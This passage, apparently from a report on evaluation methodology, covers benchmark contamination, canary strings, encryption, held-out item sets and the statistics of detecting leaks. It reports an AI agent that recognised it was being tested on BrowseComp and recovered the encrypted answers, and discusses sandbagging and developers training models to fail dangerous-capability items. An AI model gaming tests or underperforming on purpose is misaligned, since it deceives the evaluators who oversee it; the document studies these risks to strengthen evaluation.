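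Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling, since Anthropic says it does filter for the string. Anthropic also says that unusual formatting can hide a document from its filters, which may explain this. A model's ability to reproduce the string doesn't prove that its developer ignored it.

The commenter was responding to the argument in *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* that, without canary strings, Google can't easily remove benchmarks that nobody thought to put on the list, a blog post in which a model works through test problems, or a discussion among ornithologists about the answer to a question on hummingbirds. Ornithologists are unlikely to add a canary string, however. The commenter answered that Google's filter should catch the blog post and the hummingbird discussion anyway, but this doesn't address the benchmarks missing from the list.

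*L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a small language model, used a text filter to check candidate training examples against six named benchmarks and removed 23 examples. The filter could not have found items from any other benchmark, and the researchers say the check doesn't prove there was no contamination.

The two kinds of filter therefore fail on different copies. Suppose that several versions of the evaluator's items turn up on the web:

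| What the crawler finds | Filter on the marker | Filter on the text |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's file of 40 published items | Removes it | Removes it if the developer has put the items on its list |
| A published item pasted into a forum without the marker | Misses it | May catch it, if the wording is unchanged |
| A translation without the marker | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| A marked blog post that discusses the answers | Removes it | May catch it, if it quotes the questions |
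| A leaked file of hazardous items with the marker intact | Removes it | Misses it, because the developer doesn't have the items |

I think the commenter is right about ordinary public benchmarks, where unmarked copies are widespread and the developer can easily get the text. For dangerous-capability tests, the last row matters more. A developer needs a copy of the items to search for their text, and the evaluator may not want to hand over 120 hazardous items with their answer keys. A developer can filter for a marker without seeing any of the items, so the evaluator should mark the unpublished files too, even though it hopes nobody will post them.

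Neither filter helps against a developer who wants to cheat. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) makes this point about developers who want to raise their scores. A developer who wants a low score could even use the marker to find the test items in its data and train its model to fail them.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to see what a developer removed. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) proposes that developers measure and publish the overlap between their training data and the tests they report. The small study above is a modest example because it gives its matching rule and the number of examples removed for each benchmark. Readers would still have to trust the developer's count, but a specific number is easier to challenge later than a general assurance.

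### Encryption, restricted downloads and licences

Jacovi and colleagues prefer to stop crawlers from reading the items at all. They recommend that owners encrypt their test files and publish the key alongside them, for example as a password-protected archive with the password on the same page. A crawler that collects billions of pages won't enter the password. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack compressed files automatically.

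They also recommend a licence that forbids distributing modified versions. Someone could then share the encrypted archive but not a plain-text copy of its contents.

Jacovi and colleagues assume that everyone involved wants clean tests and won't try to cheat. This assumption is often reasonable for a public leaderboard, where the main danger is carelessness, but less so for dangerous-capability tests, because a developer may benefit from a wrong result.

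A stricter option is a gated download, which requires users to log in or get the owner's approval. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has this kind of restriction. Gating should stop crawlers that follow the usual rules. Anthropic, for example, says its crawler does not access pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA. But gating can't prevent someone who has downloaded the items from posting them elsewhere.

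These protections stop different people:

| Protection | Whom it stops | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Developers who filter for it | Developers who don't filter, and anyone who removes the string |
| Encrypted file with a public password | Crawlers | Any person or AI agent that finds the password |
| Gated download | Crawlers and people without access | Approved users who share the items |
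| Licence against modified copies | People and websites that respect the licence | People who ignore it |

The protections work better together. An evaluator could put its 40 items in an encrypted archive, include a canary string in every file, and add a licence that forbids plain-text copies. If an approved user carelessly reposted the files, the string might still keep them out of training data.

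These measures don't protect an item that the evaluator sends to a company's model during a test, since the company can keep it. Jacovi and colleagues advise researchers not to test such models until the company promises not to train on the test data. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities can hardly refuse to test the most advanced models, but it can ask for the promise in writing before sending any items.

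A watermark in the wording of the questions can survive when someone strips out the canary string. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), researchers had a language model rewrite questions with a slight preference for certain words. A reader wouldn't notice the preference, but a model trained on enough of the questions picks it up, and a statistical test can then detect it in the model.

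The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on data to which they had deliberately added the marked questions. They could detect the contamination more confidently when the questions appeared more often, and the signal was stronger when scores had risen more. This is an advantage over a canary string, which can't be used to tell whether scores changed. Other models did about as well on the rewritten questions as on the originals.

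Those models were tiny by current standards, and a thorough paraphrase or a translation would probably weaken the mark. For laboratory questions, an expert would also need to check that the language model's rewriting hadn't changed the meaning, since swapping "warm" for "hot" could ruin the baking item.

### An AI agent that found the answers

OpenAI's BrowseComp test measures how well AI models find obscure facts on the web. OpenAI encrypted the answers, but the key was public. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had got past this protection.

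Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on all 1,266 BrowseComp problems in a multi-agent set-up. In 11 cases, the model's answer came from benchmark material it found online. In two of those, the model worked out that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and recovered the protected answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, it tried the same thing on 16 other problems and failed.

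The effect on the score was small. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved eight, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent run, Anthropic found three such answers and simply marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic also flagged 11 answers in Claude Sonnet 4.6's multi-agent run. That model solved only five of the problems when Anthropic reran them, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

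The eight problems that Claude Opus 4.6 solved again also show that marking every leaked item wrong can be too harsh, because a model may copy an answer it could have found on its own.

I don't find the small correction very reassuring, though. A single key protected the whole test, so a model that recovered it for one problem could read the answers to all 1,266. The score changed little because the model rarely tried this and usually failed, but the encryption wasn't the reason for either. Newer models may try or succeed more often.

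According to The Decoder, Anthropic did not treat the behaviour as a security problem, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. That seems fair, but it means the evaluator has to set the limits. A published password stops crawlers, which don't look for passwords, but a capable agent with web access can look for one, as a person could, and has a reason to when it is stuck on a difficult problem. Gating offers more protection here, and a login requirement was among the obstacles that stopped some of the attempts.

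In BrowseComp, the model used what it found to answer correctly. A model that recognized a dangerous-capability test might instead answer wrong on purpose, which would look to the evaluator like an ordinary wrong answer.

The hypothetical evaluator could deal with most of this by running its 40 published items without web access. If a test needs the web, the evaluator should use unpublished items, block any site known to carry test material and check the logs for signs that the agent searched for the test. Even then, an agent may type part of an unpublished item into a search engine, so the evaluator should treat any item run with web access as less secret. It should also report how many answers it discarded and the score before and after discarding them, as Anthropic did.

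## Setting up a held-out set and comparing its scores with public ones

Canary strings, encryption and gated downloads make a leak less likely, but evaluators still need a way to detect one. They usually withhold some items of the same kind as the published ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. A model that does much better on the published items has probably trained on them.

*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) gives an extreme example of contamination. Researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the public test questions of several benchmarks. On NarrativeQA, a reading-comprehension test, it scored over 99 out of 100, while GPT-4o, the best model on the public leaderboard, scored 80.4. When the researchers left NarrativeQA out of the training data, GPT-2 scored 13.5. Contamination is usually less obvious, so the evaluator has to choose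 the held-out items carefully and work out how large a gap could arise by chance.

### Why the hazardous items are a poor comparison

The hypothetical evaluator's 120 hazardous items are a poor comparison set for the published items, even though nobody outside has read them, because the evaluator withheld them for their content. Many ask about the steps where amateurs usually fail, so they are probably harder than the published ones. A model that had never seen any of the items would then score lower on the hazardous ones, and the evaluator might mistake this gap for contamination. If the hazardous items were easier instead, the difference in difficulty could hide real contamination.

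This is why the evaluator also held out 40 of its 80 publishable items at random. Suppose two models get the same scores on the published and hazardous items:

| | 40 published items | 40 held-out items | 120 hazardous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 55% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 55% |

Model A has probably memorized some of the published answers. Model B probably hasn't and just has more difficulty with the hazardous items. The evaluator couldn't tell these two cases apart without the middle column.

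*Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark of scientific experiments, has a split that would cause this problem. The researchers took the outcomes for its public tasks from published papers and designed its private tasks with partner laboratories, using unpublished experiments. A model can't have memorized results that nobody has published, so the private tasks are a good test of prediction. But they come from different laboratories, and no journal has selected them for interesting results. A model may therefore do worse on them because they are harder to predict, even if it memorized none of the public results.

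The evaluator should split the items at random before it runs any model, so that nobody can choose a split that produces a convenient result. It should also keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split. If one version of the baking question is public and another is held out, a model that memorizes the first will probably solve the second too, and the gap between public and held-out scores will shrink.

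### Testing whether a gap is real

Even with a random draw, the two scores will differ somewhat by luck. The standard error measures how much. If a model solves a share p₁ of n₁ published items and a share p₂ of n₂ held-out items, the standard error of the gap is:

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant if it is more than about twice its standard error, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

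Suppose a model scores 80% on the 40 published items and 65% on the 40 held-out items. The standard error of the difference is √(0.16/40 + 0.2275/40), or about 10 percentage points. The 15-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in either direction about 13% of the time. The result is inconclusive, because the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points higher on the held-out items to 34 points higher on the published ones.

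With 400 items in each set and the same scores, the standard error of the gap falls to about 3 points. The gap is then nearly five times its standard error, so luck is no longer a reasonable explanation.

The hypothetical evaluator can therefore detect only contamination that raises scores by a large amount. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points, it would need about 135 items in each set. An evaluator with 40 in each could easily miss a gap that size, so if it reports no significant gap, it should also publish the range of plausible gaps.

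The formula assumes that the items are independent, which is often untrue. In *LABBench2* (2026), Laurent, Bou and colleagues describe a biology benchmark with 400 questions about DNA and protein sequences. A biologist wrote 20 types of question, and a program turned each into 20 variants. If a model gets either all or none of the variants of each type right, the 400 questions provide only as much information as 20. In that case, the evaluator should split the types at random, rather than the individual questions, and calculate the standard error from the number of types.

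The formula also fails for very small sets and for scores close to 0% or 100%. Truong and colleagues cite a report that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and 0 out of 10 recent ones. The formula gives a standard error of zero, which is clearly wrong. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of dividing the successes between the two sets, works better here. It gives a probability of about 1 in 92,000 of getting such a lopsided result by chance. But the problems weren't randomly divided between the two sets, so the recent ones may also have been harder.

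An older model can help distinguish an uneven random split from contamination. Suppose a model that finished training before the evaluator published anything scores 70% on the published items and 62% on the held-out ones. It can't have memorized either set, so the published items are probably a little easier. If a later model scores 80% and 65%, only about 7 points of its 15-point gap are new. The evaluator can get this baseline with little extra work by running several models on all 80 items just before it publishes half of them.

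### When a model does worse on the published items

A developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test, so a lower score on the public items than on the held-out ones can also be suspicious. The developer may have trained the model to fail the public items.

In the hypothetical suite, a model that solves 65% of the items in every part gets 130 out of 200. To bring it below the 60% rule-out threshold, its developer has to lower that score to 119 by making it fail 11 published items it would otherwise have solved. The model then solves 15 of the 40 published items (37.5%) and 26 of the 40 held-out ones (65%). The gap of 27.5 points has a standard error of about 11, which makes it statistically significant, so the comparison would probably detect even the smallest amount of cheating that gets the model below the threshold.

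The test is much weaker for a model just above the threshold. A model that solves 122 items only has to fail three more to fall below it. If the model could solve 24 items in each set, failing three published ones would give it 52.5% on the published set and 60% on the held-out set, and a gap of 7.5 points could easily be luck. The evaluator can remove the incentive to fail published items by applying the threshold only to the 160 unpublished ones, and can still use the published items to look for a gap.

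A significant gap can arise even if nobody intended to fool the evaluator. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they might reasonably use published test questions as examples. The model would then refuse the published items more often than the held-out ones. To check for this, the evaluator can count refusals separately from wrong answers and test a version of the model without this training. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists access to such a version among the things evaluators need to measure a model's full ability.

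The comparison also misses broader kinds of underperformance. If a developer trains a model to do badly on anything that resembles a laboratory test, its scores fall on both the published and held-out items. The same happens if a model sandbags whenever it notices a test. Evaluators can use the held-out set to detect a developer's targeting of particular items, but they need other methods, such as fine-tuning the model to recover hidden abilities, to detect these broader kinds.

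### Public and private sets in practice

One of the best examples of a random split is *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether AI systems give hazardous responses to users' prompts. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool. Developers can ask for the practice set, and 10% of it is public. The official set stays confidential and determines the grades. MLCommons also wrote reserve prompts that it can swap into the official set to check for overfitting, which here means doing well only on familiar prompts.

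With sets this large, chance has little effect on the gap between the scores. If a system responds safely to 90% of the prompts in both sets, the standard error of the gap is about 0.4 points, so even a 1-point gap would be significant if the prompts were independent. But *AILuminate* measures behavior rather than capability, so a system could refuse every hazardous prompt and still have the knowledge to answer them. Writing 24,000 prompts that ask for something harmful is also much easier than writing 24,000 laboratory problems whose answers an expert must check.

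Some other well-known private sets don't concern dangerous capabilities. Truong and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, as one of the benchmarks that restrict access to part of their content. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has a public set, a semi-private set that a few outside companies may have seen, and a fully private set. Bucknall and colleagues explain that OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private set because the fully private puzzles would have had to pass through OpenAI's systems.

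Government evaluators also use unpublished tests, but these are usually separate tests rather than the held-out half of a public one. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. According to CAISI (2026), two of these were held out: PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating software into other programming languages, and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. Judging by DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated from its tests that it was about eight months behind.

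It is tempting to conclude that DeepSeek trained on the public tests. The model scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, but only 44% on PortBench. However, GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same drop:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 points |
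| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 points |

PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. The results do support CAISI's claim that DeepSeek looks better on the benchmarks it chose to report. CAISI had committed to its own list beforehand, so it couldn't have picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. But the two programming tests differ in so many ways that the drop in score between them can't measure contamination.

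CAISI's only dangerous-capability test in that evaluation, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges from a platform run by Arizona State University, was not one of the two held-out tests. Old hacking challenges are especially prone to leaks, as Lee and colleagues found when an agent with web search copied solutions from the internet.

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. They used "a small set of public and private benchmarks", according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench, a public test with 41 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The leading American models did much better on both tests.

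Two such different tests put the models in the same order, which is mildly reassuring because contamination of one wouldn't affect the other. But a matching order wouldn't reveal modest inflation. Splitting ExploitBench at random wouldn't help much either, because with about 20 tasks in each half, even a 25-point gap could be due to chance.

### How a held-out set stops being held out

Keeping a benchmark private prevents contamination only until the evaluator tests a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can log the questions. The announcement of the 2026 discussion session at ICLR claimed that private benchmarks make contamination "impossible by design", but this is true only before the first such test. After the hypothetical evaluator has tested models from five companies this way, each company could have all 160 unpublished questions.

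The evaluator doesn't send the answer keys, but a developer can hire experts to answer the questions. A developer that wants a low score may not need the answers, because it can train its model to say it doesn't know.

Grading can also leak the answer keys. An evaluator that uses another company's language model as the grader sends that company the question, the tested model's answer and the scoring rubric. An item writer who tries a draft question on a company's chatbot to see whether it is hard enough also gives that company a copy. Evaluators can avoid both leaks by grading on their own computers and giving item writers a model that runs locally.

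Evaluators can test open-weight models, which anyone can download, without showing the questions to the developer. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware CAISI controlled, so DeepSeek had no access to the PortBench tasks. For closed models, evaluators have to rely on a promise from the developer that they can't easily check. Secure enclaves, which a later section covers, might eventually solve this.

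Until then, the evaluator could divide its 120 hazardous items at random into two sets of 60. It would use one set for closed models and keep the other for models it can run itself. If a later open-weight model from one of the same companies did unusually well or badly on the first set, the evaluator would have reason to suspect a leak. But each model would take a shorter test, so its score would be less precise.

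Repeated scoring leaks information even if nobody keeps a copy of the questions. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model that can solve 65% of the items, and the evaluator reports each version's score on the 40 held-out items. Each score has a standard error of about 7.5 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 scores will be around 51% on average. The developer could release that version, which is no less capable than the other 19, and truthfully report a score well below the 60% threshold. Versions of the same model tend to fail the same items, so the real effect would be smaller but still favour the developer.

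Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has a partial solution. According to Truong and colleagues, entrants get feedback on one set of data while they develop their models, and are ranked at the end by their scores on a hidden set. An evaluator could similarly give a developer feedback on the published items during development and score only the final model on the unpublished ones. If the evaluator has to score several versions on the unpublished items, it should report how many.

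### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The funder of a test may also have access to it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In January 2025, after OpenAI's o3 had set a record on it, a forum post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to OpenAI's funding. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

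Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received shortly before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as a supporter but did not explain who had access to what.

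Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu replied to the forum post that Epoch AI and OpenAI had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the problems for training. He also mentioned a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen. But *bruce's shortform*, a forum summary of the dispute, reports that Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer said this set didn't exist yet. Epoch AI wrote in its clarification that it was still finalizing 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. So no finished holdout set was available to check the o3 result when OpenAI announced it.

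None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders can't verify a verbal agreement. Even a developer that kept a promise not to train on a test could use its problems to choose between versions of its model. Picking the highest-scoring version would raise the final score, just as picking the lowest of 20 versions would reduce it.

Epoch AI apologized for its lack of transparency and promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they took part. It also now publishes separate results for the problems OpenAI has and those it doesn't. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the benchmark's three easier tiers at the time, but solutions to only 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. The 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it could be due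 to chance.

When Epoch AI ran the tests below, Tier 4, the hardest tier, had 48 private problems. OpenAI had 28 of them with their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20 completely. On this tier, the gap is reversed. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5 Pro, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5.2 Pro, and the GPT-5.4 announcement.

| Model | Solved among the 28 that OpenAI had | Solved among the 20 held out |
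|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", and called the GPT-5.4 Pro gap statistically insignificant. Whether the GPT-5.4 Pro gap is significant depends on the test. The standard-error formula gives about a 3% chance that luck would produce such a large gap, while Fisher's exact test, which is safer with so few problems, gives about 7%. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Fisher's test gives about 3%.

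The likeliest explanation for these three results is that the 20 held-out problems are easier, since OpenAI has no reason to make its models fail at mathematics. The same results would look alarming in a bioweapons test. The three results also aren't independent evidence, because the models took the same test and came from the same company. Epoch AI's announcements don't explain how it chose the 20 problems. It could check their difficulty by publishing the same breakdown for models from Google or Anthropic, which have no special access to either set. If those models also do better on the 20, the problems are easier. A difference in difficulty could also hide some inflation in OpenAI's scores on the other 28.

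The 20 problems are no longer completely secret, either. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy by entering all 48 problems in the companies' web apps, and later tested GPT-5.2 Pro on the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's computers have therefore received the 20 questions, though not Epoch AI's solutions. The table shows no sign that this helped, since the number of solved problems roughly doubled in both columns.

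For a dangerous-capability test, an evaluator should be stricter than Epoch AI was with the easier tiers. Withholding only the solutions makes it harder for a developer to raise its score, but a developer that wants its model to fail needs only the questions. If a developer pays for such a test, the contract should deny it access to both the questions and the solutions, and the evaluator's report should state who paid and what they could see.

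### Rotating, retiring and releasing items

Since unpublished items gradually leak, the evaluator has to replace them. *Science Prediction Universe* describes a plan to keep adding private tasks and to retire public ones if contamination is detected. Waiting for detection works for obvious leaks, but with 40 items in each set, an evaluator might use a contaminated item for years before the gap in scores became significant. A fixed schedule is safer, so the hypothetical evaluator could replace 10 of its 40 held-out items every year, and sooner if it learned of a leak.

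It could then publish the 10 retired items after a delay, perhaps a year, if they were still harmless. Outsiders could read the questions behind older results and look for mistakes. This would also allow a better test for contamination, because the evaluator would already know how well models did on those items when they were secret. If new models suddenly improved on the 10 released items but not on the ones still held out, differences in difficulty couldn't explain it. The evaluator couldn't release the 120 hazardous items, because retiring them wouldn't make them safe.

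Writing replacement items takes expert time. Generating new ones from templates, for example by changing the temperature and ingredients in the baking item, takes less. But a developer that works out the template can prepare for all the variants, so templates protect better against memorized answers than against deliberate gaming.

The main drawback of replacing items is that scores from different years become harder to compare. LABBench2 replaced LAB-Bench, on which some models scored close to the maximum. The new version covers similar skills but mostly drops multiple choice, and often requires the model to find the relevant paper or data itself. Laurent and colleagues ran current models on both versions, and accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on the new one. Without those runs, a reader might have thought that models had become worse at biology.

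Overlapping runs also make it possible to put old and new items on one scale. CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the model abilities and item difficulties that best fit all the results. Two models can then be compared even if they were tested on different items, provided enough other models link the two sets. On the scale that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model rated 200 points higher than another has about three times the odds of solving an item.

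Suppose the hypothetical evaluator replaces its items with ones that are 200 points harder, and that the items within each version are equally difficult. A model that solved 65% of the old items had odds of 65 to 35, or about 1.86. The harder items reduce those odds by a factor of three, to 0.62, so the model solves about 38% of them. The rule-out threshold has to fall by the same calculation, from 60% to about 33%. If the evaluator left it at 60%, it would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the capability.

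This conversion can go wrong if the linking models have memorized some of the old items. The old items then look easier than they are, and the replacements look harder by comparison, so the evaluator lowers the threshold too far and sets off false alarms. If the linking models have instead learned to fail the old items, the threshold ends up too high, and a dangerous model could score below it. The evaluator should therefore link the two versions using items it has never published and models it runs on its own computers.

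## Choosing a sample to publish and working out what it shows

Comparing scores on public and held-out items can show that a model has seen the public ones. But people who read the public items usually want to know whether the held-out items are any good. How much they can learn about that depends on how the owner chose which items to publish.

| How the owner chose the items | What a reader can infer | What stays unknown |
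|---|---|---|
| At random from a stated list | The share of faulty items, the main topics and the range of difficulty on that list, with a margin of error | Anything about items that weren't on the list |
| As typical examples | The format, and what the owner considers ordinary | How much the other items vary, and how many are faulty |
| As safe to show | The format, and that the owner can write at least a few sound items | Whether the hidden items are similar |

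Many reports include only an example or two of the second or third kind. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard asks for just one.

### Faults in a random sample

Suppose that 40 of the hypothetical suite's 200 items have wrong answer keys, so the grader rejects every correct answer to them. A model that solves 70% of the other 160 items then scores 112 out of 200, or 56%. That is below the 60% threshold, so the evaluator wrongly rules out the capability. An outsider who reads five items might miss the problem.

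If K of a suite's N items are faulty, the chance that a random sample of n items contains exactly k faulty ones is:

C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the hypergeometric formula, which applies when the same item can't come up twice. For a sample with no faults, k is 0 and the formula shrinks to C(N − K, n) / C(N, n). With five items from the suite, that gives:

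(160 × 159 × 158 × 157 × 156) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.32

The outsider would therefore see five sound items about 32% of the time, even though a fifth of the suite is broken.

In practice, the outsider doesn't know how many items are faulty and has to estimate the number from the sample. If 89 of the 200 items were faulty, five random ones would all be sound 5.1% of the time, and if 90 were faulty, 4.8% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, an outsider who sees five sound items can therefore rule out only a fault rate of about 45% or more, though the true rate may be far lower.

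Lower fault rates take many more items to rule out:

| Fault rate to rule out | Faulty items out of 200 | Sound random items needed | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 90 | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 40 | 13 | 15 |
| 10% | 20 | 27 | 30 |
| 5% | 10 | 51 | 60 |
| 1% | 2 | 155 | 300 |

The last column is a shortcut for large suites. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance that n random items are all sound is about (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when n × ln(1 − p) is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So if all n items are sound, the reader can rule out a fault rate above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. The shortcut overestimates the number of items needed when the sample is a large part of the suite, because each sound item the reader checks raises the share of any faulty items among those left.

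The same arithmetic fits an estimate by METR (2026), an organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own. METR thinks it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths to find a model's 99% horizon, the length of task it completes 99% of the time. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty. If 2% were, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

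Faults are common enough to worry about. When METR (2026) revised its suite of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily get the points without doing the task. Some of the changes may have been minor, but even if only the 15 removed tasks were seriously faulty, someone who read five tasks chosen at random would have had a 63% chance of seeing none of them.

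These calculations assume that the reader recognizes every fault. A reader who notices only half of them would find nothing wrong in five random items from the hypothetical suite about 59% of the time, instead of 32%. Even if one of the five is faulty, the number of faulty items in the suite could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 142.

The owner also has to publish the first sample it draws. With 40 faulty items, an owner that kept drawing until it got five sound ones would need only about three attempts on average, and could still truthfully say that a computer picked them at random. To rule this out, the owner can fix the numbered list of items first and then let a public lottery result determine the draw. It can also let outsiders choose which items to open from a set it has committed to cryptographically, as a later section explains.

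### Topics in a random sample

Random items are also an inefficient way to learn what a suite covers. Suppose the 200 items fall into ten topics of 20 items each. The chance that five random items miss a given topic is C(180, 5) / C(200, 5), or about 59%. Each topic has about a 41% chance of appearing, so the reader sees about four of the ten topics on average.

A random sample of 40 items would cover 9.9 topics on average, but it could still miss small topics. It would miss a topic with only five items 32% of the time, which could matter if those items tested the step most likely to stop an amateur.

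The owner could avoid all this by publishing a list of topics with the number of items in each. The list takes a few lines and reveals less than 40 full items do. Readers can then use random items to check the list. If the owner says that 20 items concern yeast and a reader finds none among 40 random items, the list is probably wrong, because this would happen less than 1% of the time if the list were right. The reader still has to compare the list with the threat model to judge whether the topics are the right ones, because items from the suite can't show this, however many are published.

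### What the published items can't show about the hazardous ones

The hypothetical evaluator's 40 published items are a random half of the 80 publishable ones. If an outsider checks all 40 and finds no faults, then by the same formula, probably no more than four of the 80 are faulty. If five were faulty, a random half would include at least one of them 97% of the time.

That is a strong result for those 80 items, but it gives no information about the 120 hazardous ones, which were excluded from the draw. The outsider would be just as likely to see these 40 sound items if all 120 were faulty as if none were. The upper bound for the whole suite is therefore 124 faulty items, or 62%. Five sound items drawn from all 200 would give a tighter bound of about 45%, despite the smaller sample.

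A reader can sometimes catch an owner who blurs the difference. If a report on this suite printed five full items, none of them hazardous, and described them as a random draw from all 200, the reader should doubt it, because such a draw has only a 0.9% chance of containing no hazardous items. The owner probably replaced the hazardous ones, which makes the sample a draw from the 80 non-hazardous items.

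The two groups may differ in difficulty as well as quality. In an earlier example, the suite covered five stages of a procedure with 40 items each, and a model did worse at each stage than at the one before. Suppose that the later stages are also the more hazardous ones:

| Stage | Model's success rate | Publishable items | Hazardous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 90% | 24 | 16 |
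| 3 | 75% | 14 | 26 |
| 4 | 45% | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 20% | 4 | 36 |

If the model does equally well on both kinds of item within each stage, it solves about 65 of the 80 publishable items (81%) but only 65 of the 120 hazardous ones (54%). Someone who read the published items and saw the model's score on them would think both the test and the procedure were easier than they are.

Something similar happened when an outsider reanalysed METR's data. The forum post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes an attempt to repeat METR's forecast using only the tasks labelled fully private in HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks. The contributor first estimated that AI could do month-long tasks in 2039, years later than METR's forecast. METR researchers replied that the filter had removed the easiest tasks. Models older than GPT-4 could do none of the remaining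 tasks, so the contributor had dropped those models, which left about two years of data instead of six. The filter also left only 32 of 170 tasks, which by itself made the margins of error about 2.3 times as wide. After the contributor put METR's shortest tasks back in, the estimate moved to mid-2030.

The contributor selected items for secrecy and unintentionally selected harder ones too. An owner that publishes only its harmless items can easily end up with a published sample that is easier than the items it withholds.

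It may still be reasonable to assume that the hidden items are about as sound as the published ones, particularly if the same experts wrote and reviewed both. But that is a judgment about the experts, and a margin of error calculated from the 40 items doesn't cover it. The owner can support the assumption with a comparison like the one Li and colleagues made between WMDP's public questions and the 122 they withheld, and could also publish redacted versions of a few of the 120 hazardous items, chosen at random. Readers could then judge what kind of task the items involve, though probably not whether the answer key was correct.

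### When the owner picks the examples

An owner that picks its own examples will usually pick good ones. If 195 of the 200 items were faulty, the owner could still publish the five sound ones. Five sound items that the owner chose are therefore almost no evidence about the fault rate.

Selection can reverse a conclusion. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compares two machine-learning methods, one of which did better on most datasets. The researchers could make the worse method look better by choosing the datasets. They also found that an inspector could detect the biased selection, but readers of a system card usually have no inspector to check for it.

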